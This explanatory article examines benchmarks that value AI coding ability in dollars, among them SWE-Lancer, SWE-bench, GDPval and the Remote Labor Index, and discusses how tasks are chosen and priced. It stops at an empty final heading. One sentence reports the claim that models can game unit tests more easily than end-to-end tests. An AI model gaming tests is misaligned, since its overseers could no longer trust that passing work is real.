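# Measuring AI Capability by the Value of Paid Coding Tasks

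## Paid coding tasks and why they became tests of AI

Companies and software projects often pay outsiders to fix one fault or add one feature. AI researchers have turned such jobs into tests. They give an AI model a job that a person was once paid to do, check the model's solution, and credit the model with the job's price if the solution passes. They then add up the prices to get a result such as "the model earned $400,000". The dollars are what people were paid for the same jobs, and no client pays for the model's work. The best-known example is SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released in February 2025 with jobs from Expensify, which makes expense-report software.

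### How people sell single pieces of coding work

Clients often post paid coding tasks on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork, where freelancers bid on them. The jobs can be tiny. In Upwork's *React Express JS Bug Fix*, a client who had joined the site in June 2026 offered a fixed $10 to repair a small bug (a fault in a program). Between 20 and 50 people sent proposals, and the client hired one. They bid without seeing the bug, because the client promised details only to the person selected.

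On a fixed-price contract the client pays first. According to Upwork's *Get Paid for Fixed Price Contracts*, the client funds the whole job or one stage of it upfront, the freelancer submits the work through the site, and the client then has up to 14 days to review it. Upwork holds the money in escrow during that time, out of reach of both sides, and the client can approve the payment or request changes, as set out in Upwork's *What happens to the money I deposit for future milestone payments?*

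The other common route is a bounty, a sum offered in advance to whoever delivers an accepted solution to a stated problem. Bounties suit open-source software because anyone may read its code and propose changes. An open-source project usually keeps its code in a repository, a shared store with a full history of changes, on a site such as GitHub. An issue is a written report of a bug or a request for a new feature. A pull request is a code change that someone submits to the project for review. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes how reviewers can attach comments to particular lines of the change. A maintainer decides which changes enter the project and accepts a pull request by "merging" it.

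Open Collective, a platform that community groups use to manage their money, runs a typical programme. Its staff offer between $100 and $1,000 for resolving an issue, depending on its importance and complexity. A developer asks for the issue, writes the code, opens a pull request and revises it after feedback. Under the rules in Open Collective's *Bounties*, the platform pays only when one of its core developers merges the pull request, and code below the project's standard earns nothing. The marketing-software project Mautic lets its users fund issues themselves. Those users must test and approve the resulting pull request before the core team will consider merging it.

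### One bug fix from report to payment

Expensify publishes the code for its app's front end, the part that users see and touch. In *Freelance Opportunities*, the company invites developers anywhere to work on the app and promises to pay for any accepted work. It posts the jobs as GitHub issues and handles hiring and payment through Upwork. In a May 2024 snapshot of Expensify's *Issues*, the titles of paid issues include a price, such as "[$250]", and a "Help Wanted" label marks the ones open to proposals.

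One of these jobs began on 3 December 2024, when the GitHub user garrettmknight (2024) posted *Add report action for deleting expenses off of processing reports*. If an employee deleted an expense from a report that was already being processed, the app left no record of the deletion, which confused the person approving the report. The app should have posted a chat message giving the person's name, the merchant and the amount.

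A developer called nkdengineer answered with a proposal. He or she traced the problem to the code for deleting an expense, which never recorded the deletion, and listed the changes needed, including one on Expensify's private servers that no outsider could make. Another participant, youssef-lr, was already writing the server change. He approved the plan but said the app should record the deletion only while the report was still being processed. On 12 December the issue was priced at $250, and a bot posted the job to Upwork and assigned a reviewer, brunovjk.

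Expensify learned to settle the approach before anyone wrote code. Its director of research and development said in *Paying Open Source Contributors with Puneet Lath*, a Frontside podcast episode from the programme's first months, that early pull requests looked nothing like what the company had expected. For a while, Expensify hired two people for the same job, paid both and merged the better code, but it dropped the experiment because it created odd incentives.

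The server work was finished by 6 January 2025, and nkdengineer's pull request was in review by 9 January. During the review, a colleague wrote that a customer was still seeing expenses disappear. The fix reached all users on 29 January. Payment was due on 5 February, after a seven-day wait to check for regressions, which are new faults that a change introduces into things that used to work. Under the rules in Expensify's *Getting Started*, a regression delays payment until someone repairs it.

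The full cost of the repair was more than the "[$250]" on the label, because Expensify also paid for the review and for the work on its servers. The thread records $250 paid to brunovjk, the reviewer. It shows no sum for nkdengineer, whose automatic Upwork offer had failed in December and who accepted a manual invitation at the end of the thread.

Before the issue could be closed, brunovjk wrote steps for checking that the bug stayed fixed: create a workspace, turn on approvals, invite someone, have that person add some expenses and delete one, and verify that the message appears in the chat. A program that carried out these steps would be an end-to-end test, which operates the running application as a user would. The more common unit test runs one small piece of code in isolation. Expensify presents end-to-end tests as a strength of SWE-Lancer because, it says, models can game unit tests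 more easily.

### Benchmarks, scaffolds and solve rates

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare models. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) was an influential early benchmark for coding. It contains 2,294 GitHub issues from 12 open-source Python projects, each paired with the pull request that resolved it. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the repair, and has to produce a change to that code. The researchers then run the project's own tests. At least one of these failed before the human repair and passed after it, and others check that older functions still work. The model solves the task if every test passes. Its score, the solve rate, is the share of tasks it solves, with each task counting equally.

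A model on its own only produces text. To work on a project, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, a working environment and repeated steps so that it can open files, run the code, read the error messages and try again. The first SWE-bench trials used something much simpler, and their results show how much a model's score can depend on the software around it. The projects averaged 438,000 lines of code, more than the models could take in at once, so a search program chose which files to show them. In one setting, it missed every relevant file on almost half the tasks. Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, solved 1.96% of the issues with files chosen this way and 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the files that the human programmers had edited.

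Better instructions can also raise a model's score. In *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional tasks from many occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) told OpenAI's GPT-5 to check its files before submitting them, for instance by converting them to images and inspecting the layout. Its win rate against human professionals rose by 5 percentage points. A benchmark score therefore measures a model together with its scaffold and instructions, even when a headline names only the model.

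The solve rate also counts every task equally, so a corrected typing error and a feature that took a month both add one to the count. In SWE-bench, the human repairs changed 32.8 lines on average, but the largest changed 5,888. A model that solves a tenth of such a collection may have solved the easiest tenth, and the percentage alone doesn't show whether it did. Similar scores also don't imply similar abilities. In one comparison, Claude 2 solved 110 issues and a smaller model, SWE-Llama 13b, solved 91, yet Claude 2 solved only 42% of the issues that SWE-Llama had solved.

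### The case for money as the unit

The prices of paid jobs can be used to weight them when scoring a model. SWE-Lancer's jobs ranged from $250 bug fixes to $32,000 features, according to Expensify. A test with nine $250 fixes and one $32,000 feature would be worth $34,250. A model that completes only the nine fixes solves 90% of the jobs but earns $2,250, under 7% of the money. A model that completes only the feature solves 10% of the jobs and earns more than 93% of the money. If price roughly follows the amount and difficulty of the work, dollars earned measure how much each model got done better than the solve rate does.

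Real collections of jobs have lopsided prices. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gathered 240 finished freelance projects, mostly outside programming, and recorded what each had cost. The median was $200 and the average about $633, with some above $10,000. The average is three times the median because a minority of expensive projects holds much of the money, so the share of projects a model completes can be quite different from the share of dollars it earns.

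Results in dollars are also easy to grasp. To understand "1.96% of issues resolved", a reader has to know what an issue is and how hard these issues were. Readers can understand "$403,000 out of a possible $1,000,000", the result Expensify reports for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-Lancer, without that background. However, they may read a meaning into the dollar figure that the test cannot support.

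Another reason for testing AI on paid tasks is their apparent link to jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that the usual economic evidence, such as how many firms have adopted AI, arrives late because technologies like electricity and computers take years or decades to spread through the economy. Testing models directly on valuable work could give earlier warning. Mazeika and colleagues want a shared measure that lets policymakers and the public follow automation as it happens, and they report "dollars earned" as one of their results. Expensify suggests that SWE-Lancer can help predict how automation will shape the careers of software engineers.

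### What a reader may infer from "$400,000"

The most modest inference is that the model can do the work. The evidence nearly supports this, because the model's solutions passed the checks on jobs with that total price. But the inference holds only if the checks are good enough to catch bad solutions, the answers were not in the model's training data, and the chosen jobs resemble the ones left out.

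The total is even weaker evidence of what clients would pay the model, because it measures what the jobs cost when people did them. Expensify offered $250 in a market where people did the repairs, but a client who could get the same patch from a machine for a few dollars would have little reason to keep offering that much. In the case of the vanishing expenses, payment also depended on a persuasive proposal, a correction to the plan, a reviewer's approval and a week without new faults. A test that begins with a written task and ends with a finished patch can skip most of these requirements.

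Success on paid coding tasks does not by itself show that a model could replace the workers. The $250 job was one piece of a larger effort in which other people noticed the problem, wrote it up, built the server side and reviewed the code. Employees also do work that appears in no job post. Lath told Frontside that engineers who fail at Expensify rarely do so for lack of technical skill. The cause is almost always poor communication and collaboration, which a coding test barely measures. But a model can affect employment well before it can replace anyone. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that professionals could save time and money by trying a model first and doing the task themselves if its output was unsatisfactory, and a firm whose staff work faster may need fewer of them.

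### From SWE-bench to the Remote Labor Index

The four benchmarks appeared within about two years, and newer models have long since replaced the ones behind their first scores.

- **October 2023:** SWE-bench moved coding tests from short exercises to real issues in large projects. It reported a solve rate and had no prices.
- **February 2025:** SWE-Lancer attached money to the tasks. It contained 1,488 of them, and some asked the model to choose between freelancers' proposals, as a manager would, instead of writing code.
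- **Autumn 2025:** GDPval extended the idea to 44 occupations. Most of its 1,320 tasks had no market price to borrow, so its makers estimated a value from the hours a task takes and the typical wage. Experts compared the models' work with that of professionals, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat them in 47.6% of comparisons.
- **Autumn 2025:** The Remote Labor Index returned to prices reported by freelancers, this time for whole projects in fields such as architecture, product design and game development. Its human judges found the best AI agent's work at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of projects.

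## How jobs are selected and turned into test tasks

To turn a finished freelance job into a test, researchers have to select it, restore the project to its state before the work began, write down what the model should do and find a way to check the result. Some jobs are dropped at each step and others are changed, so a model's dollar total depends on these choices as well as on the model.

### SWE-Lancer's coding tasks and choice tasks

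All 1,488 tasks in SWE-Lancer come from one company, Expensify. OpenAI took them from its open-source app and the freelance programme around it, and their prices total $1 million. The work ranged from 15-minute fixes to features that took several weeks, according to *Can LLMs earn $1M from real freelance coding work?*, an article in the newsletter Engineering Enablement. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a few of the jobs. One simple repair stopped the app from making unnecessary requests to another program. A $1,000 job dealt with profile pictures that differed from page to page. One of the more complex jobs involved video playback that had to work on the web, iPhones, Android phones and desktop computers.

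Some tasks ask the model to write the fix. OpenAI describes the set-up in the system card, a safety and capabilities report, released with its o3 and o4-mini models. As in SWE-bench, the model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the human fix. The text includes steps for reproducing the fault and a description of the desired behaviour. OpenAI then runs end-to-end tests that the model could not see while it worked.

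OpenAI had professional engineers write those tests by hand, and each set went through three independent reviews. Engineering Enablement reports that there were 100 engineers. SWE-bench could use only issues whose human repair came with tests, because its makers had no other way to grade a model. By adding tests afterwards, OpenAI could also include repairs that came without them.

In the remaining tasks, the model chooses between plans. Expensify hires a freelancer only after comparing the proposals under an issue, and SWE-Lancer turns that decision into a task. The model sees the original proposals and the code from before the repair, then picks a proposal. In an example from The Decoder, freelancers had proposed ways to insert images on an iPhone. The model had to weigh how well each plan handled different clipboard formats, whether it kept permission requests to a minimum and how closely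 it followed the iPhone's usual behaviour. The answer is right if it matches the choice people made at the time.

Such a task is a multiple-choice question, so a model can earn money by guessing. *SWE-Manager* (Tan, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small model to make these choices, sorted the 265 public tasks of this kind by number of proposals. Of these, 39 had two proposals, 61 had three, 36 had four, 57 had five, and 72 had six or more. A program that picked blindly would be right up to 27% of the time. Because a correct pick earns the full price of the issue, blind picking would bring in roughly $70,000 of the $264,500 on offer, assuming price has little to do with the number of proposals. The format also guarantees that one of the listed proposals is right, whereas a real reviewer can reject them all and wait for a better one.

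### The public half

OpenAI released part of the collection as SWE-Lancer Diamond so that others could run it. The Decoder reported that this public set was worth $500,800 at release. On 17 July 2025 OpenAI published a revised version that corrected several faults affecting the dollar results. It also removed the need for an internet connection during the test, a main reason scores had varied between runs. The public set is now worth $453,800.

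Tan and colleagues attribute $189,300 of the public total to 198 coding tasks and $264,500 to 265 choice tasks. Since 58% of the money is for picking a plan, a model could earn more than half the total without writing any code. Anyone comparing two dollar figures from SWE-Lancer needs to know whether both cover the same kinds of task.

The number of tasks depends on which version a researcher runs. The version of *SWE-Lancer* in Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made AI tests hosted on a UK government account, omits three coding tasks because of faults, leaving 195 coding tasks and 460 tasks in total.

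In the Inspect Evals version, the agent (the model and its scaffold) can run commands and Python programs inside a prepared copy of the project. It can also call a "user tool" that rebuilds the app with the agent's changes, starts it and operates it as a user would. This takes three to four minutes and performs the same steps as the final grading, but reports the outcome differently. The agent can therefore test its changes before submitting them.

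### The issues that never get a bounty

Soon after SWE-Lancer appeared, a user named naterush looked through some of its tasks and wrote about them on the discussion forum LessWrong. The post, *naterush's Shortform*, questioned OpenAI's claim that it had filtered its issues less than SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people have checked for faulty tests and unclear descriptions. OpenAI may have filtered less, but Expensify had already done some filtering. In the issue threads, naterush found comments questioning whether an issue suited external contractors and was contained enough to carry a bounty. The issues that pass this check are mostly self-contained, meaning that someone can do them from the written description and the supplied files, without further knowledge of the organisation.

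Selecting jobs that outsiders can handle makes scores higher than they would be on a company's ordinary work. Suppose a company has 100 open issues and offers bounties on the 40 that an outsider could handle. A model solves 20 of those 40, but would solve only 6 of the other 60, which depend on old decisions or on conversations between colleagues. Its solve rate would be 50% on a benchmark built from the bounties, but only 26% across all the company's issues.

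Two further filters have the same effect. OpenAI says the dollar values are what real freelancers were paid for solving the tasks, so the set leaves out any issue that no freelancer could solve. Work on Expensify's private servers is probably scarce too, although OpenAI lists back-end development, the programming of the parts that users never see, among the kinds of work SWE-Lancer covers. Outsiders cannot change Expensify's server code, and in the case of the vanishing expenses someone inside the company had to write that part.

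### What the freelancers could see and the agent could not

The other complaint is that the agent lacked relevant information. It got the opening description of the issue but not the comments below it, which included design work on the solution in the three issues that naterush sampled. About 75% of issues also had screenshots or videos in the description or comments, and the agent could not view them. The user tool returned only text, so the agent also could not see how its own work looked on screen, as a freelancer fixing a misplaced button could.

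Missing information of this kind lowers the score. An agent that could have written the repair may fail because it never saw what "wrong" looked like. naterush expected an agent given images and comments to do much better on the same tasks.

A larger study provides evidence that the comments matter. Tan and colleagues collected 2,852 issues with bounties from open-source projects, matching each payment to a proposal as SWE-Lancer did, and read a random sample of 339. Discussion helped shape the final plan in 273 of them, about 80%. Participants narrowed the repair, dropped risky steps or borrowed an idea from a competing proposal. The share across all bounty issues is probably lower, because the researchers had kept only issues with at least two complete proposals and a clearly stated reason for the choice, and such threads contain more discussion than most.

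Giving the agent the whole thread would also be unfair, because the thread includes the winning proposal, which would leave the agent little to do but write the code. Some of the "design work" that naterush saw may have been such proposals. The freelancer who wrote the winning proposal had only the comments posted before it, so giving the agent only those comments would be a closer comparison. The agent would then have the staff's clarifications but not the answer. Screenshots of the fault raise fewer problems, since the freelancers had them from the start and they seldom reveal the fix.

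naterush's evidence is thin. The point about comments rests on three issues. The 75% figure must come from some other count, since no share of three issues comes to 75%, and the post does not give its size. The complaint about selection is sturdier because it follows from how a bounty programme works: a company decides which jobs to offer to strangers. What nobody has measured is how much easier those jobs are than the rest.

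The two flaws also don't cancel out. Giving the agent screenshots would raise its score on the bounty issues, but the result would still apply only to those issues.

### How the Remote Labor Index chose its projects

For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues started with all 64 categories of work on the Upwork marketplace, rather than with one company, and removed those they could not turn into a repeatable test. One person had to be able to do the work alone and remotely, without talking to the client, and a judge had to be able to assess the result immediately in a web browser. These rules excluded tutoring, photography, project management, customer service and search-engine optimisation, whose effects take time to appear. They also excluded much programming work, including mobile apps, desktop apps and back-end development. According to the main text, 43 categories remained, although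 an appendix gives the number as 45.

The researchers then posted a job for each category on Upwork, mostly to buy finished projects, together with the client's brief and files, rather than commission new work. The 358 freelancers they recruited had done an average of 89 earlier Upwork jobs, and they supplied 550 projects for between $15 and $200 each, with an average of $41. When an AI agent completes a project, the index credits it with the amount the freelancer reported for the original job, about $633 on average, rather than the price the researchers paid for a copy.

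The researchers removed more than half of the 550 projects during checking, for instance because they required contact with a person or used file formats that the judging website could not display. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories. The researchers found 33 of these online, outside Upwork, and asked the makers for permission, the time taken and the price. They rewrote every brief under the same three headings, asked freelancers for missing files and replaced real company names and logos with invented ones. They kept 230 of the projects private to keep the answers out of training data.

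The sellers also did some of the selecting. Each freelancer decided which old jobs to offer and had to confirm that they had the right to sell them. This probably kept out confidential work and favoured pieces that people were proud of.

Like SWE-Lancer, the index has biases in both directions. Its projects involve no teamwork or client contact, which makes them easier for an AI than remote work in general. But Mazeika and colleagues also dropped content writing and related categories, reasoning that AI could already do many of those projects and including them would reveal little. This makes sense for a test meant to separate strong models from weak ones, but it lowers the result as an estimate of how much freelance work AI can do, because it leaves out jobs on which the agents would have earned money. The best agent's first-round result of 2.5% covers only the projects that remained.

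The projects resemble jobs on the market, at least in length. They took people 28.9 hours on average, which matches what the researchers found for 275 jobs completed by 60 randomly chosen Upwork freelancers.

### How little of the index is coding

Upwork divides web, mobile and software development into 12 categories. Only three of them are among the 23 categories in the index: web development, game design and development, and web and mobile design. A few of the index's other categories, such as data extraction, can involve programming, but most of the 23 cover work like video, animation, architecture, product design, illustration and music.

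The programming projects also differ from Expensify's. One brief is for a browser game in which the player merges identical falling objects into bigger ones, with background music and a total size under 5 megabytes. Another is for an interactive map of the world's happiness scores, linked to a second chart that explains each country's result. The agent builds both from scratch, so it doesn't have to find a fault in a large body of code that other people wrote, which is most of the difficulty in repairing an existing app. We therefore can't infer much about an agent's ability to do SWE-Lancer's kind of work from a low score on the index, or about its ability in video or architecture from a high score on SWE-Lancer.

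Mazeika and colleagues defend this mix by arguing that earlier benchmarks concentrated on software, research and writing, while real freelance work is far more varied. But they estimated Upwork's variety by sorting the names of its categories, so a small category counts as much as a huge one. They note that a count of actual jobs would lean further towards software. Coding is therefore probably a smaller part of the index than of the market it represents.

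### Job adverts turned into short exercises

A third approach keeps only the outline of the job. Noever and McKee (2025), in *Can AI Freelancers Compete?*, started with about 9,000 adverts from the data-analysis section of the marketplace Freelancer.com. So that a computer could mark the answers, they used the title, description and skill tags of each fixed-price advert to produce a small problem with a known answer. For example, an advert for a phone app that trains a shared AI model across many users' devices might become a request to implement one algorithm. This produced 1,115 tasks with about four automatic checks each. A model had one attempt per task, with no tools, and had to pass every check to earn the advert's price.

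The prices are estimates. An advert gives only a budget range, which may differ from what the client finally pays, and Noever and McKee considered the midpoint of that range too noisy to use. They instead trained a statistical model to predict each job's price from its five main skill tags, and used the prediction as the price of the exercise. The predictions accounted for about 65% of the variation in price across a set of adverts held back for checking. They valued the tasks at about $1.6 million in total and tested four fairly small AI models.

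| Model | Tasks solved | Solve rate | Dollars credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 877 | 78.7% | $1,521,617 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 862 | 77.3% | $1,491,372 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 764 | 68.5% | $1,327,080 |
| Mistral 7B | 474 | 42.5% | $702,372 |

The dollar figures in Noever and McKee's study are inconsistent, so at least one must be wrong. They give the average price as $306, and 1,115 tasks at that price come to about $341,000, not the reported $1.6 million. They also report that the tasks Claude 3.5 Haiku solved were worth about $1,735 each, which would be impossible if the whole set were worth $341,000. The solve rates are more reliable because they do not depend on the prices.

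Even without this error, the totals would be hard to compare with SWE-Lancer's, because these exercises are much easier. Claude 3.5 Haiku earned about 95% of the money here, while the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned about 40% on SWE-Lancer. Both collections have a headline value above $1 million, so the dollar totals alone could make the smaller model look like the better freelancer. Noever and McKee describe each exercise as modest in scope and warn that their results probably give too optimistic a picture of an AI freelancer.

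### Whether the price still belongs to the task

An example in the study's appendix shows how much an exercise can differ from the advert it is based on. The advert is for an expert in Celonis, a program for analysing business processes, to work at one of the Big Four consulting companies. The requirements are a technical degree, programming experience and a keen interest in corporate finance. The budget is €20,000 to €50,000. The post is permanent and involves several rounds of interviews, so it was not really a freelance task.

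The test made from the advert lasts 60 minutes and has four multiple-choice questions and four small text puzzles. One question asks for the Python command that deletes rows with missing values. One puzzle gives the model four process names with their durations and asks it to list those that took longer than 200 milliseconds. The questions are somewhat related to the skills in the advert, but the client budgeted €20,000 for someone to use those skills for months on a company's real problems, not to answer questions like these.

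The study's totals also give no sign that expensive exercises were harder. If prices still reflected difficulty, the tasks a model failed should be more expensive on average than the ones it solved. If the whole set is worth about $1.6 million, the tasks failed by Mistral 7B, the weakest of the four models, averaged about $1,400 and the ones it solved about $1,480, although Noever and McKee believe the tasks it failed were more expensive. By the same calculation, the tasks Claude 3.5 Haiku failed averaged only a few hundred dollars. These averages depend on the $1.6 million total, which is doubtful.

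A job's price remains meaningful if the original client would have accepted the model's output as the work they were paying for. Most of the Remote Labor Index meets this condition, because the agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the same product. The price is a looser match for projects where the researchers removed features from the brief that the freelancer had delivered, because it is still the price of the freelancer's version. The company Revelo has built a small private test from 20 jobs on Freelancer, Upwork and similar sites. This test also stays close to the original jobs, keeping each client's specification and the price at which the job closed. In one job, the client wants a simple, modern desktop program with a login window.

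SWE-Lancer's coding tasks also pass if their tests are good, because the model has to produce what Expensify wanted, a working repair to its app. The choice tasks fail because the model only has to pick the best plan, while Expensify paid the freelancer who carried it out. By this standard, $189,300 of the $453,800 in the public set is assigned to tasks that require the work the money originally paid for.

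## How a dollar value is put on a task

Benchmarks have used four kinds of figure for what a coding task is worth: the bounty a company posted and paid, the price a freelancer reports for past work, the award for fixing a security flaw, and the hours the task takes multiplied by an hourly wage. These figures can differ severalfold for the same bug.

### Posted bounties

Expensify sets the price itself. Puneet Lath told Frontside that staff offer "$500 or $1,000 or whatever it is depending on the bug". They choose the price before anyone has finished the fix, so it is an estimate of the work required. For the vanishing expenses bug, Expensify posted the $250 price nine days after the report and four weeks before the developer's code was in review.

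The developer may receive more or less than the labeled price. An earlier version of Expensify's contributor rules tied pay to speed. If the company merged the pull request within three business days of an employee assigning the issue, the developer got a 50% bonus. If merging took more than six, the developer lost 50%. A $250 repair could pay as much as $375 or as little as $125. Expensify ended the contract if there was no pull request 12 business days after assignment. The company later deleted this schedule, along with a $50 reward for the first person to report a valid bug.

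Expensify kept the penalty for regressions. According to its guide to pull requests, each regression found within seven days of release cuts both the developer's and the reviewer's pay by 50%. Expensify then withholds payment until seven days after the regression is fixed. It also warns newcomers that they risk not being paid if their Upwork profiles are unverified.

A benchmark that copies the label counts $250 in all these cases. Under the old schedule, a benchmark that uses the sum paid would have valued a quick repair at three times a slow one, even if the code was identical. Both figures also omit some of the buyer's costs, such as the review and server work in the vanishing expenses case. Some platforms also charge the buyer a fee. Under Algora's *Simple, transparent pricing*, a developer who fixes an open-source issue receives the whole bounty and the client pays a 9% fee, so a $250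 fix would cost the client $272.50.

Other buyers set prices differently. Until July 2020, Open Collective paid $100 for issues of "minimal or unknown complexity", $200 for simple ones and $500 for medium ones. A job whose difficulty nobody had estimated therefore got the lowest price, however hard it turned out to be. Open Collective's current bounties also take account of an issue's importance. The accounting program hledger has a *Regression bounty* of $50 for fixing any regression, regardless of how long the repair takes.

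The typical error of a posted bounty is thus a bad forecast, rounded to a convenient number on one buyer's private scale.

### Prices that freelancers report

To price the projects in the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues asked the people who had done them. Each person gave either the amount they had earned or a fair price for recreating the work from scratch. When someone gave a range, the researchers used the midpoint. They consider the prices accurate because clients often paid them, but some may be prices that no client agreed to.

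The most expensive project cost $22,500, almost 16% of the value of the whole index. Mazeika and colleagues report an average of $632.60 per project and a total of $143,991, but that total divided by all 240 projects is only about $600. Nearly all of the difference is due to missing prices. The researchers have prices for about 95% of the projects, or roughly 228, and $143,991 divided by 228 is about $632. The other dozen projects are still in the test, so an agent that completes one adds to its count of successes but earns nothing.

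The researchers did not adjust the prices for inflation, so the sums somewhat understate what the same work would cost today. Most projects with a known completion date are from the past five years.

Faulty or flattering memory is harder to correct for. The freelancers whom Mazeika and colleagues recruited had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, over 89 jobs, and earned $23,364, or about 26 hours and $263 per job. The projects in the index took about as long, 28.9 hours on average, but their average price is more than twice as high. Generous recollection could explain the gap, but so could other factors. The sellers chose which old jobs to offer and may have picked their best-paid ones, 33 projects came from outside Upwork, and a few very expensive projects pull the average up. These averages aren't enough to tell which explanations are right.

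### Awards for security fixes

Many organisations pay outsiders who report security flaws, and they usually pay more for more dangerous flaws. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) builds tests from 40 such flaws in 25 open-source systems. In the patching tasks, an AI agent gets the details of a known flaw and has to change the code so that a prepared attack fails while the software still works. The value of the patch is the award for fixing the flaw, which is separate from the award for reporting it.

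These fix awards range from $10 to $7,621.25 and average about a quarter of the reporting award. For three of the flaws, the ratio is set by the Internet Bug Bounty, a programme that rewards security work on open-source software. It gives 80% of an award to the person who found the flaw and 20% to the project that has to repair it, regardless of the size of the repair.

A patch can therefore have a high dollar value because the flaw was dangerous, even when the repair is trivial. One flaw in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let users delete projects that belonged to other organisations. An AI agent fixed it by adding one condition to one line of code, which limited deletions to the user's own organisation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their valuation leaves out the extra care needed to satisfy a project's reviewers. Their headline figure of $69,508 in completed patches combines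 the results of eight agents, so an award earned by more than one agent is counted more than once. Counting each award only once gives a total of $14,793.50.

Security programmes pay roughly four times as much for finding a flaw as for fixing it. Under its old rules, Expensify instead paid more for fixing, with $50 for finding a bug that might then cost $250 to fix. Neither ratio depends much on whether finding or fixing is harder. The likely reason for the difference is that an undiscovered security hole can do great harm, whereas any user may notice that a button doesn't work.

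### Hours multiplied by a wage

Most GDPval tasks had no price, so Patwardhan and colleagues calculated one:

value of the task = estimated hours × median hourly wage for the occupation

A task's dollar value is the average of experts' estimates of the hours it takes, multiplied by the occupation's median hourly wage from official US statistics. A ten-hour task in an occupation with a median wage of $40 an hour is worth $400. Across the full set, values range from $8.53 to $32,028.70, with an average of $391 and a median of $147. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) applies the same formula to the 220 public tasks to compare the value of AI output with the energy spent on it. It credits a model with a task's value when the model's output beats or ties with an expert's.

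Estimates of how long a task takes can differ widely, and the dollar value changes with them. Patwardhan and colleagues give the public tasks an average of 9.49 hours, worth $398, in one place and 404 minutes (6.7 hours), worth $361, in another. The longer figure appears to come from experts who rated the tasks, and the shorter one from times that the tasks' creators reported and reviewers then checked. The median wage used to value those hours is probably too low, as Patwardhan and colleagues note, because the people they recruited had an average of 14 years' experience.

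The formula also gives a higher value to work that takes longer. If the estimated hours double because the instructions are confusing, the value doubles too, although the client gets the same document. And since no client had to agree to the figure, a two-day report is valued at two days' wages even if nobody would have bought it.

### One bug at several prices

Suppose a hypothetical bug on Expensify's list of issues is labeled $250. A developer spends ten hours on it, including writing the proposal, testing on phones and in browsers, and replying to the reviewer. The fix then causes one regression.

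| Source of the price | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Posted bounty | The sum on the label | $250 |
| Freelancer's report of earnings | $250 less the 50% penalty | $125 |
| Freelancer's estimate of a fair price | 10 hours at $22 | $220 |
| Hours times wage | 10 hours at $54 | $540 |

The $22 hourly rate is the average price in the Remote Labor Index divided by the average hours. The $54 rate comes from the same calculation for GDPval's public tasks, using the 404-minute figure. Valuing a real bug by GDPval's method would mean using the median wage for software developers instead.

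The highest value is more than four times the lowest, for the same code. The gap can widen further depending on who estimates the hours. The wage method gives $162 if the estimator is a staff engineer who knows the app and would need three hours, and $1,080 if the estimator is a newcomer who would need 20. A model that produced the patch could be credited with any of these sums, though its ability would be the same.

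### What a price contains besides difficulty

Part of the gap between $22 and $54 an hour comes from where people live. Because Expensify recruits worldwide, a developer in a country with low living costs can accept $250 for a job that a developer in San Francisco would refuse at that price. GDPval applies American wages to every task. Some people also accept less because they want the experience. Lath told Frontside that some of Expensify's returning contributors were new graduates or people changing careers.

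A task's dollar value also depends on the occupation of the person who would do it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the average project in the Remote Labor Index, which took a freelancer 29 hours. Lawyers are expensive partly because few people are allowed to do their work, so two hours of contract review are not necessarily harder for an AI than a week of animation.

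Buyers pay more when they are in a hurry and less when they have little money. Expensify offered 50% more for a repair merged within three days. The budgeting program Actual Budget runs on donations, and its *Paying Reviewers for Administrative Work* describes a fixed pool of $1,000 a month, which the project divides among its reviewers mainly by the number of lines of code they check. If the reviewers together check twice as many lines in a month, the pay per line roughly halves, even though each line is no easier to check. This scheme covers only reviews, but a fixed pool for repairs would have the same effect.

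Bargaining can give two people different pay for the same job. Open Collective fixes the bounty for newcomers, but contributors who have completed at least three issues, including two of medium complexity, may be able to negotiate a project price or an hourly rate for complex work. Newcomers on a crowded marketplace have less bargaining power. The $10 Upwork job drew at least 20 proposals, so the client had little reason to offer more.

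Prices also have to make up for unpaid work. Expensify guarantees payment only to people it hires after accepting their proposal. Everyone else may have traced the fault and planned a repair for nothing, and the company won't investigate whether the winner borrowed from an earlier proposal. Suppose five developers each spend two hours on a proposal for a $250 job, and the winner spends another eight hours writing the code. The winner makes $25 an hour, but the group has worked 18 hours and makes less than $14 an hour. Developers who keep applying need the pay from jobs they win to cover the time they spend on jobs they lose. In a coding benchmark, the model gets the job without competing for it, yet its score includes the part of the price that compensated people for the risk of working unpaid.

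### Price, cost and benefit

The price of a repair differs from its cost to the worker and its value to the buyer. Suppose a fault in a payment form is blocking $50,000 of sales, and a developer fixes it in ten hours for $250. If the developer could have earned $15 an hour elsewhere, the job cost $150 in lost earnings and left the developer with a gain of $100. If the company keeps 20% of its sales as profit, the repair is worth $10,000 to it, minus the $250 payment and the cost of reviewing the code.

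Any price between $150 and nearly $10,000 would have left both sides better off, but competition between developers pushes the price towards the bottom of that range. A second repair might take the same ten hours and fix a screen that hardly anyone opens. If staff judge only the work involved, it could also carry a $250 bounty, and a benchmark would credit a model with $250 for each repair, even though the second brings the company almost nothing.

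GDPval's formula estimates the worker's cost, because it counts only time and wages. A security award is closer to the buyer's benefit, since it rises with the harm the flaw could have done. The posted bounty and the freelancer's reported earnings are prices, which fall somewhere between the two. If SWE-Lancer had valued the payment form repair by the sales the fault was blocking, the repair would have counted for $50,000, a twentieth of the benchmark's $1 million total, instead of the $250 bounty.

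For the same reason, a model's earnings do not show how much it would add to the economy. They do not even show how much a client would save, because the client would have to pay to run the model and check its work.

### Whether expensive tasks are harder

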